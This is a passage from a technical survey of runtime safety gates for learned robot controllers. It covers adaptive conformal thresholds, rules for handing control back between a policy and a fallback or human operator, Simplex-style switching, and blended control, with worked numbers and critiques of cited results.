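With fewer than 30 examples, the threshold would be negative and the gate would permit nothing.

This margin is probably too small for a real robot. The simple formula applies to one probability, but the gate needs a bound that holds for every state and action at once. Successive measurements also resemble one another, so 10,000 time steps contain less information than 10,000 independent examples. And the margin depends on the total amount of data, so it shrinks even for a situation the robot has never encountered.

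Liu and colleagues did not test the shrinking margin. In their main experiments, they fixed $\tau$ at 0.25 by hand. The controller instead became more cautious by changing how it ranked the permitted actions. Five networks estimated each action's long-term reward, and the controller averaged the highest and lowest estimates, giving the lowest more weight as predicted risk rose. If the highest estimate is 10 and the lowest is 2, an action with a 5% risk scores 9.6, and one with a 20% risk scores 8.4.

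In one simulated navigation task, the average safety cost was 36.93, compared with 109.87 for a standard learning method without safety measures. The reward was also lower, at 5.39 compared with 11.37. These results support predicting risk separately for each action, but they are not evidence for a threshold that changes with the amount of data.

### Tightening when conditions change quickly

A policy that continues to learn on the job can adjust to new traffic, but it may have accidents before it does. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tightens the threshold when conditions seem likely to change faster than the policy can adapt. In this method, ASASC-NS, one network summarises recent traffic as a list of numbers and another predicts the list ten updates ahead. The distance between the two lists, $A_t$, measures the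 expected change. From earlier training, the method also estimates $C_{\text{adapt}}$, the largest change after which the policy usually returned to safe driving in time. The threshold is

$$
\tau_t = \tau_0 - \lambda \max\left(0, \frac{A_t}{C_{\text{adapt}}} - 1\right).
$$

With $\tau_0 = 0.20$ and $\lambda = 0.10$, the threshold stays at 0.20 as long as the expected change is within the policy's capacity. It falls to 0.15 when the change is 1.5 times the capacity, and to zero at three times the capacity. If the predicted risk of the policy's action exceeds the threshold, the gate substitutes the permitted action with the lowest predicted risk, or a cautious fallback if no action is permitted.

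In simulated motorway merging, the gate reduced violations from 6.90% to 5.10% of the 1,000 time steps after a change in traffic. Adding a safety penalty to the policy's training reduced them to 4.40%. But the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every time step, so each 1,000-step period contained about 500 further changes. These figures reflect driving in constantly changing traffic, not recovery after a single change.

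Some of the numbers also contradict their definitions. For the gate alone, the table gives the highest violation rate in any 1,000 steps as 3.35%, but a maximum cannot be lower than the average, which is 5.10% over periods of the same length. The version with only the training penalty has the same problem. Even if the improvement is real, the experiment does not show whether moving the threshold caused it, because Tomashevskiy did not test the same gate with $\tau_0$ held constant or report how well the cars completed the task.

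### Correcting the threshold after errors

The gates so far predict when they should be more cautious. Engineers can also let the gate run and move the threshold whenever it makes too many errors or too few. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced a rule of this kind, adaptive conformal inference, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It keeps conformal prediction's ranking of recorded scores but changes the error level used to choose the rank:

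$$
\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t).
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ the current level, $\gamma$ the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. If an error for a gate is defined as a false alarm, each false alarm lowers the level and so raises the threshold. A success without an alarm raises the level and lowers the threshold, by a smaller amount.

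The table shows five executions that would all have succeeded, with a target of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and 99 recorded scores. It assumes that engineers find out whether each alarm was false.

| Execution | Level | Threshold, as a rank among the 99 scores | False alarm? | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th | No | 0.100 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 90th | Yes | 0.105 − 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.060 |
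| 3 | 0.060 | 94th | Yes | 0.060 − 0.045 = 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 99th | No | 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98th | No | 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.025 |

Another false alarm would lower the level to −0.020. The required rank would then be above 99, so the threshold would be infinite and the gate could not raise an alarm. It would take six more successful executions to bring the level back to 0.010, where an alarm is possible again, and the gate would miss any failure before then.

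The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The level cannot fall far below 0, because the gate then raises no alarms, or rise far above 1, because every execution then triggers one. After $T$ updates, this gives

$$
\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.
$$

The result holds even if new executions do not resemble the recorded ones. In the example, the right-hand side is $19/T$, so it takes 1,900 executions to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target. A larger step size reduces this number but makes the threshold move further after each error.

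### Correcting for harm itself

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea directly to decisions in *Conformal Decision Theory*. Their rule adjusts a setting that controls how cautious a system is, using the loss that follows each decision. For a gate, the setting can be the threshold itself:

$$
\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \gamma\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t),
$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm in task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the average harm that the operator accepts. Suppose there is a threshold $\tau_{\text{safe}}$ below which harm never exceeds $\varepsilon$. If the gate starts at or above it, the threshold can never fall more than one step below it, and

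$$
\text{average harm} \le \varepsilon + \frac{\tau_1 - \tau_{\text{safe}} + \gamma}{\gamma T}.
$$

A robot that cannot stop safely may have no such threshold. The rule then lowers $\tau$ after every accident, but the extra interventions may not reduce harm.

Even when the guarantee holds, it permits bursts of accidents. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, each harmless task raises the threshold by 0.001, and an accident with a harm of 1 lowers it by 0.049. After 200 harmless tasks, the threshold is 0.20 higher, and four accidents in a row would still leave it slightly above where it started. The average harm over the 204 tasks would be below 2%. As with the unused budget in CPSS, past safety allows more risk later. Even if the gate prevents every accident, its threshold keeps rising until accidents happen again.

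Engineers can limit this by setting a maximum threshold, $\tau_{\max}$. The same addition then shows that the total harm in any $m$ consecutive tasks is at most

$$
m\varepsilon + \frac{\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\text{safe}}}{\gamma} + 1 .
$$

With $\tau_{\max} = 0.30$, $\tau_{\text{safe}} = 0.20$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, this limit allows three more accidents than the average rate would. It applies only to the total number of accidents, so they could all occur in the few tasks with a child nearby.

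### Outcomes that nobody observes

The harm-based rule can be applied after each task because an operator can see whether anyone was hurt. Correcting false alarms is harder because, once the gate has stopped the robot, nobody knows whether the policy would have succeeded.

Suppose the gate stops 20 of 100 executions, and 12 of those would have succeeded. Of the 80 it lets run, 76 succeed. The actual false-alarm rate is 13.6%, because the gate stopped 12 of the 88 executions that would have succeeded without it. But the operator sees only 76 successes, four failures and 20 stops. If the operator counts every stop as justified, the recorded false-alarm rate is zero. Adaptive conformal inference then keeps lowering the threshold, so the gate stops more and more executions. If the operator counts every stop as a false alarm, the threshold rises until the gate misses failures that it used to catch.

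Leaving out the stopped executions also biases the calibration. Suppose engineers regularly reset the threshold so that 5% of recorded successes would exceed it. The records contain only successes that scored below the old threshold, so each reset lowers the threshold and excludes another 5% of the successes that still passed. After eleven resets, the gate lets through only $0.95^{11} \approx 57\%$ of the executions that would succeed. The false-alarm rate is then 43%, although each reset was meant to give 5%.

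The pessimistic shield that learns its model has a similar problem. When it blocks an action because it has too little data, it collects no more data on that action and keeps blocking it. In the aircraft environment, the shield kept the agent on the first route that seemed fairly safe, even though an unexplored one might have been safer. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore lets the agent take a random action in 5% of steps, whether or not the shield permits it. Without these exceptions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

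A gate could make similar exceptions by letting the policy continue after a randomly chosen 10% of alarms and counting each of those outcomes ten times. In the example, about two of the 20 stopped executions would continue. The estimated number of false alarms would be right on average, but with two observations it could only be 0, 10 or 20. The exceptions would also allow about 0.8 extra failures per 100 executions. These failures may be acceptable in a simulator or with soft objects, but not when the robot is carrying a knife near a person.

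A safer option is for the gate to pause the robot until a person decides whether it may resume. If the robot resumes and succeeds, the alarm was false. But people will mostly approve the cases that look harmless, so the outcomes of the others stay unknown. Engineers can also calibrate the gate during supervised trials, in which it records alarms without acting on them and a person stops the robot only when necessary. Then only the executions that the person stopped have unknown outcomes.

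If none of this is possible, the operator can still calculate a range. The rate is 0% if all 20 stops were justified and 20.8% if all were false alarms. The 5% target falls within this range, so the operator can't tell whether the threshold should go up or down and has no sound reason to move it.

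## When to hand control back

Stopping an execution for good leaves the task unfinished and its outcome unknown, so many gates let the policy resume once the danger seems to have passed. The simplest rule uses a single threshold. The fallback acts while the score is above it, and the policy acts the rest of the time. Near the threshold, control can then switch back and forth every few steps, either because the score is noisy or because the fallback itself lowers the score. For example, a backup controller moves the robot away from a shelf, the score drops just below the threshold, and the policy resumes the same approach to the shelf.

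### Nine scores near the threshold

Engineers have three common remedies for this oscillation. Hysteresis sets a stricter condition for returning control to the policy than for leaving the policy in control. A minimum dwell time keeps the fallback in control for a set period after each takeover. The third remedy requires several consecutive alarms before the gate takes over.

The table applies each remedy to the same made-up scores, with an intervention threshold of 0.50. P means the policy is in control, and F means the fallback is. For simplicity, the scores do not depend on which one is in control.

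| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| One threshold | P | F | P | F | P | F | P | P | P |
| Hysteresis: return only below 0.40 | P | F | F | F | F | F | F | P | P |
| Dwell time of three steps | P | F | F | F | P | F | F | F | P |
| Two consecutive alarms | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P |

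With one threshold, control switches six times. Hysteresis reduces this to two, but the fallback acts for six steps instead of three. If the score normally stays above 0.40 in some part of the task, the policy may not regain control there. With the dwell time, control switches four times and the fallback also acts for six steps, including step 8, when the score is at its lowest.

Requiring two consecutive alarms prevents every change only because the gate never acts. If the danger at step 4 was real, the gate missed it. Even when the alarms persist, requiring $n$ of them delays the takeover by $n-1$ checks. With five checks per second, waiting for a second alarm adds 0.2 seconds. In a gate like SafeLoop, which computes the risk about once a second, waiting for three alarms would add about two seconds.

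### What a handover costs a person

Frequent handovers are especially tiresome when the fallback is a person, who has to stop other work and understand the situation each time. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) measures this burden much as the later ThriftyDAgger does, by adding the time for handovers to the steps under human control. Each takeover involves two handovers, so if one handover takes as long as $L$ robot steps, ten two-step takeovers add up to $20L + 20$ steps, while two ten-step takeovers add up to only $4L + 20$.

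In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger set the return threshold at a tenth or a half of the takeover threshold. It made 46% to 79% fewer handovers than SafeDAgger, which uses one threshold for both. But it needed more human actions in two of the tasks, so it reduced the total burden there only if a handover took longer than 4.3 steps in one and 7.6 in the other.

Besides having a gap between its thresholds, LazyDAgger compares the policy's proposed action with the person's actual action while the person is in control, whereas SafeDAgger relies on a predicted difference. In a cloth-folding test on a real robot, Hoque and colleagues set LazyDAgger's two thresholds to the same value. Handovers still fell from 53 to 21 over ten trials, and successes rose from two to eight. A more accurate score can therefore reduce switching without hysteresis. ThriftyDAgger, their later method, also sets a stricter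 condition for returning control to the robot than for letting the robot keep it.

*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda et al., 2024) uses a single threshold but returns control only after the score has stayed below it for a set number of consecutive steps. Its method, RND-DAgger, scores how unfamiliar a state is by training one network to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. The prediction error is small in familiar states and large in new ones. In a simulated car race, RND-DAgger called the expert 368 times, compared with 3,437 for a version of LazyDAgger. On a simulated running robot, RND-DAgger made more calls, 708 compared with 312. The two methods also use different scores, so these counts do not show which return rule is better.

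### Two thresholds for a robot that may fall

Oscillation can also be dangerous when no person is involved. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained simulated legged robots in one environment and moved them to another with different physics. Each robot had a task policy for walking or running and a protective policy for staying upright. Yu and colleagues found that switching between the two policies at a single threshold often caused oscillation, which took the robot into states unfamiliar to both. They do not report how often this happened or how much a second threshold helped.

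Their score $\psi$ is high when the robot is safe. It estimates how well the protective policy would do if the task policy took one more step first. With thresholds $\kappa_{\text{task}} \le \kappa_{\text{protect}}$, the rule is:

- If the task policy is in control and $\psi < \kappa_{\text{task}}$, the protective policy takes over.
- If the protective policy is in control and $\psi > \kappa_{\text{protect}}$, the task policy resumes.

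A two-stage search in the new environment sets both values. It starts with both at 1, so only the protective policy acts. The first stage lowers $\kappa_{\text{task}}$ in small steps until the robot falls or otherwise becomes unsafe, then goes back one step. The second stage lowers $\kappa_{\text{protect}}$ in the same way until a second trial is unsafe or the thresholds meet. Lowering $\kappa_{\text{protect}}$ lets the task policy resume sooner. The search therefore causes at most two unsafe trials. It returns the thresholds that earned the most reward. As published, the algorithm records the best reward before it checks whether the trial was safe, so it could in principle return thresholds from a trial in which the robot fell.

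The limit on falls reduced performance. Yu and colleagues compared their two-stage search with Bayesian optimisation, a general method for finding good settings in few trials, on the same two thresholds. Across the four robots, their search earned 9% to 21% less reward, but Bayesian optimisation caused an average of 7 to 10.3 failed trials. Two falls and a slower walk are probably better for a robot that a fall could break.

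The method also needs a protective policy that still works in the new environment. On three of the robots, the protective policy stayed safe there for 75% to 100% of the maximum time, compared with 15% to 30% for the task policy.

### Reverse switching and its cost

In the original Simplex design, the backup controller kept control until someone re-enabled the other controller by hand. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added reverse switching, an automatic return to the neural network, and proposed two rules for when it should happen. Under the first, the gate simulates the network's next steps (ten in two of the case studies) and returns control if none would trigger another takeover. Under the second, the gate returns control once the robot is far enough from the boundary at which a takeover occurs.

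They used the second rule for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. The backup takes over if the next step would leave too little room to brake and stop 0.2 m from an obstacle. At top speed, braking takes another 0.2 m, and 0.01 m allows for blind spots between sensors, so the limit is 0.41 m. To return control, the gate requires room for five more steps at top speed:

$$
0.41 + 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.81 \text{ m}.
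$$

The extra 0.40 m rules out an immediate second takeover. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, however, it would keep the backup in control until the rover left. The rover, which is 0.2 m across, could drive along the middle at top speed before a takeover, but afterward it would never have the 0.81 m free on both sides required to hand control back.

The return rule does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the takeover condition applies again as soon as the network is back in control. Phan and colleagues also report that the exact size of the margin made little difference. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and in those runs it was in control for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds. Their main results concern retraining the network while the backup was driving, which raised the number of runs in which the network reached its target unaided from 865 to 970 out of 1,000. They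 did not compare return rules.

A dwell time can reduce performance much more than a margin does. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a gate for a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 m of a planned path. The fallback was a slower path-following controller, limited to 0.5 m/s. They simulated the fallback from many starting positions and set the dwell time to the longest it took to settle back on the path, 12.45 seconds.

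| Controller on the square track | Average speed | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Policy with gate | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
| Fallback alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |

The gate kept the robot within the limit, but the robot was hardly faster than with the fallback alone and strayed further from the path. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6.2 m during one dwell period, and the straight sides of the track are only 7.5 or 10 m long. If a corner triggers a takeover, the policy controls the robot for little of the next straight. On a gently curving track, the gate barely changed the policy's speed, from 0.544 to 0.543 m/s.

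Jäger and colleagues blame both the dwell time and an overcautious safe region. They did not vary the two separately, so we don't know how much is due to the dwell time. They suggest an average dwell time, which permits some quick returns if the average interval between switches is long enough. A gate could also check directly whether the robot has settled. Their simulations counted it as settled after 1.5 seconds within 0.1 m of the path, and with that test a gate could return control much earlier after a small deviation.

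### How AutoIntervene decides both handovers

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses different evidence for taking control and for returning it. The robot has two arms, and its policy plans 100 actions at a time from three camera images. The operator holds a second pair of arms that mirrors the robot's movements, so a correction can start from the robot's current position.

The monitor compares the current images and the first 40 planned actions with moments stored from the policy's training demonstrations. For a stored moment $m$, the visual similarity is that of the worst-matching camera:

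$$
s(m) = \min_{c}\ \text{similarity}\big(\text{current image}_c,\ \text{stored image}_c\big).
$$

The monitor selects up to 16 visually similar moments. For each arm, it then measures how far the planned actions $A$ are from the recorded ones $A_m$, scaled by their usual variation $\sigma$:

$$
d(m) = \left\lVert \frac{A - A_m}{\sigma} \right\rVert .
$$

It averages this distance over the three closest matches and takes the worse arm's average as the action risk. The visual support is the average similarity of the same three matches. A plan passes if its visual support is high enough and its action risk, averaged over up to five recent checks, is low enough.

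| | Policy in control | Operator in control |
|---|---|---|
| Stored moments searched | Windows of 40 moments in 16 demonstrations | All |
| Lowest visual support accepted | 5th percentile | 30th percentile |
| Highest action risk accepted | 95th percentile | 70th percentile |
| Checks per second | 5 | 30 |
| Control changes after | Two consecutive failed checks | Two consecutive passed checks |

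While the policy acts, the search windows can only move forwards, so the monitor can't match a scene to a similar-looking one from an earlier stage of the task. If all the windows reach the end of their demonstrations, the check fails. When the operator is in control, the monitor searches everything, because the operator may have completed part of the task.

Tang and Zhi calculate the percentiles from six successful demonstrations kept out of training, and they recalculate the thresholds after each round of retraining. The return condition is strict enough that between 30% and 60% of the moments in those demonstrations would fail it, depending on how often the two scores fail together. The takeover levels apply to single checks, and a 30-second execution has about 150 of them, so unlike a conformal band, these levels do not limit the false alarm rate per execution to 5%.

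### Tests of the gate itself

Tang and Zhi tested the handovers while the robot opened the lid of a box. In ten runs they moved the box 5 cm, which made the grasp fail, and in ten others they left it in place. They counted a takeover as correct if it came between the move and three seconds after the failed grasp. They counted a return of control as correct if the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid.

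| Gate | Failures with a correct takeover | Takeovers that were correct | Correct takeovers followed by a correct return | Normal runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, 5 steps before return | 80% | 16% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, 30 steps before return | 80% | 16% | 75% | 90% |
| AutoIntervene without visual support | 0% | – | – | 0% |
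| AutoIntervene without action risk | 90% | 100% | 56% | 0% |

LazyDAgger never returned control to the policy, because the policy's actions during recovery still differed too much from the operator's. RND-DAgger often took control again soon after returning it, and waiting longer before each return did not reduce the unnecessary takeovers.

The last two rows each remove one score. Without visual support, the monitor missed every moved box because the planned actions still looked normal. Without the action score, it often returned control at the wrong time. In a separate test, Tang and Zhi lowered the object without changing its appearance much. The full monitor took over in all ten runs, after repeated failed grasps had pushed its search windows to the end of their demonstrations. With windows that could not advance, it took over in only three.

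These are good results for a real robot, but ten runs is a small sample. A gate that interrupts a quarter of normal runs still has about a 6% chance of interrupting none in ten. The other two gates were also adapted for the comparison, with thresholds set by their original procedures, and a gate that interrupts 80% or 90% of normal runs has a badly placed threshold for this task. Tang and Zhi did not test their own scores with the same condition for interrupting and for handing control back, so the experiment supports the complete monitor but not hysteresis in particular.

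### Results for the retrained policy

The other experiments used the gate to collect training data and then tested the policy without the gate. For each of seven tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box, the policy first learned from 30 demonstrations. Over two rounds, Tang and Zhi added the operator's corrections from five successful runs per round and retrained the policy. For comparison, they trained other policies using either corrections from runs where the operator chose when to take and return control or ten extra full demonstrations. Each policy then made 25 attempts at its task without help.

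| Training data | Average success | Extra operator control per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| With ten more demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| With corrections timed by the operator | 68.6% | 180 s |
| With corrections timed by AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 123 s |

AutoIntervene's policies succeeded more often than those from operator-timed corrections on five tasks and less often on two, by one attempt out of 25 each. On two longer tasks, three rounds raised success from 28% to 88% and from 8% to 48%. The method also worked with two other ways of generating actions, which reached 92% and 80% success on the first of these longer tasks.

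Tang and Zhi suggest that operators held on to control too long, which added examples of situations the policy could already handle. They did not test this by combining operator-timed takeovers with automatic returns, so better-timed takeovers could also explain the gain. The operator times include only the seconds spent moving the robot. An operator who has to take over immediately must also stay beside the robot while the policy works, and that waiting time could easily exceed the 57 seconds AutoIntervene saved per task.

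## Learned switching under a hard safety requirement

Engineers can set margins, dwell times and return thresholds by hand, or they can train the whole switching rule. At every step, the learned gate chooses either the untrusted controller, which is the robot's policy, or the backup. It should choose the policy as often as possible, but the robot must never reach an unsafe state. Safety is therefore a hard constraint here, and harm is not treated as a penalty to be weighed against using the policy more.

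Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for vehicles and aircraft that follow a leader. They model the system as a finite set of states in which each of the two actions leads to one known next state. In the basic version, a step under the untrusted controller earns a reward of 1 and a step under the backup earns 0. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The best gate is the switching rule that earns the highest total reward without ever reaching an unsafe state.

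### Too late and too early

One common rule forecasts what the untrusted controller will do over a fixed time and switches to the backup if the forecast reaches an unsafe state. Miller and colleagues use a three-state example to show that this switch can come too late. In the start state, the backup keeps the system where it is, while the untrusted controller moves it to a middle state, from which both controllers lead to a crash. A one-step forecast from the start reaches only the middle state, which is not itself unsafe, so the gate lets the untrusted controller continue and the crash becomes unavoidable. A longer forecast fails in the same way if the system takes longer to crash after the crash becomes unavoidable. For example, a two-second forecast is too short for a truck that needs ten seconds to brake.

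The second rule, which Nesti and colleagues used for their pendulum, switches to the backup at the edge of the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep the system safe. This is safe if the system starts inside the set, but the switch can come too early. Suppose the untrusted controller always returns from the middle state to the start, while the backup would crash from the middle. Then only the start is recoverable, so the gate never lets the untrusted controller act, and the system gets no reward. Always using the untrusted controller would be just as safe and would give a reward of 1 at every step.

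A walking robot whose backup locks its joints would fall if the backup engaged in mid-stride. A gate that requires a working backup at every moment might therefore never let the robot take a step.

### A penalty that rules out accidents

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a rule by trial and error to collect reward, does not respect a separate safety limit. Miller and colleagues therefore build the limit into the reward. They leave the reward $r$ unchanged in safe states and replace it in every unsafe state with

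$$
-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)},
$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $n$ is the number of states. No original reward may be negative. They prove that if the best achievable total under the new reward is zero or more, the rule that achieves it is safe and has the highest original reward of all safe rules. If the best total is negative, no safe rule exists.

The proof compares the most that a rule could gain with the least that an accident would cost. Even a reward of $r_{\max}$ at every step forever adds up to only $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Some optimal rule depends only on the current state, so in a system without randomness it must start repeating itself within $n$ steps. If it ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so at some step $k$ smaller than $n$. After discounting, the penalty is then

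$$
\gamma^k \cdot \frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)} > \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma},
$$

which is more than all the rewards together. Every unsafe rule of this kind therefore has a negative total, while a safe rule never pays the penalty and cannot fall below zero.

With three states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty is about 13.7 and the rewards total at most 10. In the first example, using the untrusted controller twice earns 1.9, but the crash that follows subtracts at least 11.1, so the best rule is to stay with the backup, which earns 0. In the second example, the best rule is to always use the untrusted controller, which earns 10.

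### Five scenarios with a leader

Miller and colleagues tested the method in simulated vehicle-following scenarios. The untrusted controller keeps the follower close behind the leader, and the backup is a more cautious version of that controller. In the simplest scenario, one car follows another along a line. In the aircraft scenario, the follower flies in three dimensions among buildings and other ground obstacles. In the fleet scenario, one gate switches the controllers of four followers.

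Miller and colleagues compared the learned gate with two gates based on forecasts. SimRTA simulates possible futures, and ReachRTA calculates a region containing every state the system could reach. Both check the forecast for unsafe states, except in the car scenario, which used the recoverable set instead. The table shows the share of time the untrusted controller was in control, averaged over 100 runs with random starting conditions.

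| Scenario | Learned gate | ReachRTA |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind a car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle behind a turning leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Fleet of four with an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither gate had a safety violation in these runs. The learned gate gave the untrusted controller more time in three scenarios and less in two, so in those two it was probably not the best safe rule. SimRTA was not included in this comparison, but it did well in a smaller one with three starting conditions per scenario. Behind the turning leader, it also had no violations and used the untrusted controller 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 48% to 53% for the learned gate.

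The smaller comparison did include violations, all in the car scenario. SimRTA had two, ReachRTA had one and the learned gate had none. The ReachRTA violation is odd, because a gate that switches at the edge of the recoverable set should be safe. The car may have started outside the set, or the implementation may have an error. The learned gate took 3 to 6 milliseconds to decide, while ReachRTA took up to 876 milliseconds for the fleet.

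Using the untrusted controller more does not necessarily improve driving. When Miller and colleagues instead rewarded the gate for keeping the car in the right zone behind the leader, the gate used the untrusted controller only 5.6% of the time. The untrusted controller always applies full acceleration or full braking, so the smoother backup was probably better at holding the car's position.

A gate that never crashes may never finish the task, but requiring it to finish creates a new difficulty. Miller and colleagues describe a system in which the gate must visit a goal once but collects reward elsewhere. Postponing the visit by another round always earns slightly more, so no best rule exists. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to requirements of this kind.

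### From the theorem to a trained network

The theorem applies to the exact optimum in the modelled system, whereas training produces a neural network that only approximates it. But the proof also shows that any rule that depends only on the current state, optimal or not, is safe if its true total reward is zero or more. In a model without randomness, engineers could check a trained gate by simulating it from every possible start state and adding up the rewards in each run. They could not rely on the total that the network predicts.

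The size of the penalty is another obstacle. A grid with ten values for each of four quantities has 10,000 states, and with Miller and colleagues' $\gamma$ of 0.995, the penalty would be about $10^{24}$. They replaced the number of states, $n$, with the maximum number of steps in a training run, 150 for the car and 400 for the other scenarios, which reduces the penalty to at most about 1,500. The argument then rules out accidents only within those steps. If outcomes are random, the penalty must also be divided by the probability of the least likely path. If the rarest outcome has a 10% chance at each of 400 steps, the penalty could be $10^{400}$ times larger, which is too large for computers to store in their usual number format.

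In practice, the evidence for safety therefore comes from test runs. Even with no violation in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 0.1%, engineers would need about 3,000 runs without a violation. These have to be new runs, because Miller and colleagues used the earlier ones to choose the network, testing it after each of 20 rounds of training and keeping the best version that had been safe. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to switch to a learned backup, then checks the finished system by applying conformal prediction again to whole executions. This check gives a statistical guarantee but does not prove that the system is safe from every state.

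Retraining the policy can also invalidate the gate. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the main attraction of a gate as separation, meaning that engineers should be able to replace the policy without repeating the safety argument. Miller's learned gate does not offer this. In the second three-state example, it allows the move to the middle state only because the untrusted controller has always returned from there. If an update changes that behaviour, the same decision leads to a crash. The gain over the recoverable set comes from relying on the untrusted controller, so engineers have to recheck the gate after every update.

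### AutoSafe: blending instead of switching

A hard switch also makes it difficult to train the policy while the gate is running. When the backup takes over, the policy's proposed action has no effect on what happens next, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next takeover. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a gradual blend. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

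$$
a = (1-w)\,a_{\text{policy}} + w\,a_{\text{backup}}, \qquad w = \frac{e^{\rho(1-m)}-1}{e^{\rho}-1}.
$$

The safety margin $m$ is 1 at the centre of the region where the backup is certified to work and 0 at the limit where it must take over. A small part of the policy network sets the sharpness $\rho$, between 1 and 25. The table shows the backup's share $w$ of the action for three values.

| Safety margin $m$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 5$ | $\rho = 25$ |
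|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 60% | 8% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A low $\rho$ brings the backup in early and gradually, while a high $\rho$ is close to a hard switch. The blend also reduces the policy's exploration noise, leaving 40% of it at $w = 0.6$.

Training sets $\rho$ to increase the task reward, not safety. The full takeover at $m = 0$ protects the robot, and training cannot change it. The blend itself does not guarantee safety, because a mixture of two actions can be worse than either. For example, if the policy would steer right around a post and the backup would steer left, an equal mixture would send the robot straight into it.

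Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a hard switch that uses the same backup. In the cart-pole task, a motor moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The cart should stand 0.1 m to one side of the centre, but the backup always pulls it to the centre. The table shows the average reward over five training runs for different takeover limits. At a limit of 0, the backup takes over only at the edge of its certified region, and at a limit of 1 it is always in control.

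| Takeover limit | AutoSafe | Hard switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 477.7 ± 2.5 | 384.5 ± 127.9 |
| 0.25 | 476.6 ± 3.3 | 395.8 ± 111.8 |
| 0.5 | 475.2 ± 2.4 | 419.3 ± 75.3 |
| 0.75 | 469.4 ± 8.1 | 430.5 ± 2.4 |
| 1 | 304.3 ± 1.4 | 304.3 ± 1.4 |

None of these runs had a safety violation. Without a gate, the policy earned 478.6 but averaged 74.4 violations, so AutoSafe removed the violations while earning almost as much. The choice of limit matters a lot for the hard switch. At a limit of 0, AutoSafe leads by 93 points, but with the best limit for each method, it leads by only 47.

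The results for the other three simulated tasks are mixed. AutoSafe was far better than the hard switch at flying a quadrotor and slightly worse at controlling blood glucose. On a four-legged robot, the best settings without violations earned almost the same, 2,015 with AutoSafe and 1,970 with the hard switch. At a takeover limit of 0, AutoSafe averaged one violation in each of the quadrotor and four-legged robot tasks, so taking over at the edge of the certified region was sometimes too late.

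Learning $\rho$ made less difference than blending. When Cao and colleagues raised $\rho$ on a preset schedule instead of learning it, performance was similar in every task but the quadrotor. They also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole, with a small onboard computer making 50 decisions per second. The system operated safely, and the backup's share fell as the policy improved. All three hardware runs used AutoSafe, so they do not show whether a hard switch would have done worse there.

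### A learned gate inside a fixed limit

AutoSafe's takeover limit suggests a more general design, in which a learned gate chooses freely within limits that a separate safety filter enforces. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes such a system, in which a learned policy chooses each command and how long to hold it. A fixed layer then predicts how the command will affect a safety-critical quantity, such as an angle. If the prediction exceeds a limit, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers set this limit below the angle at which the backup would need more force than the motor can supply.

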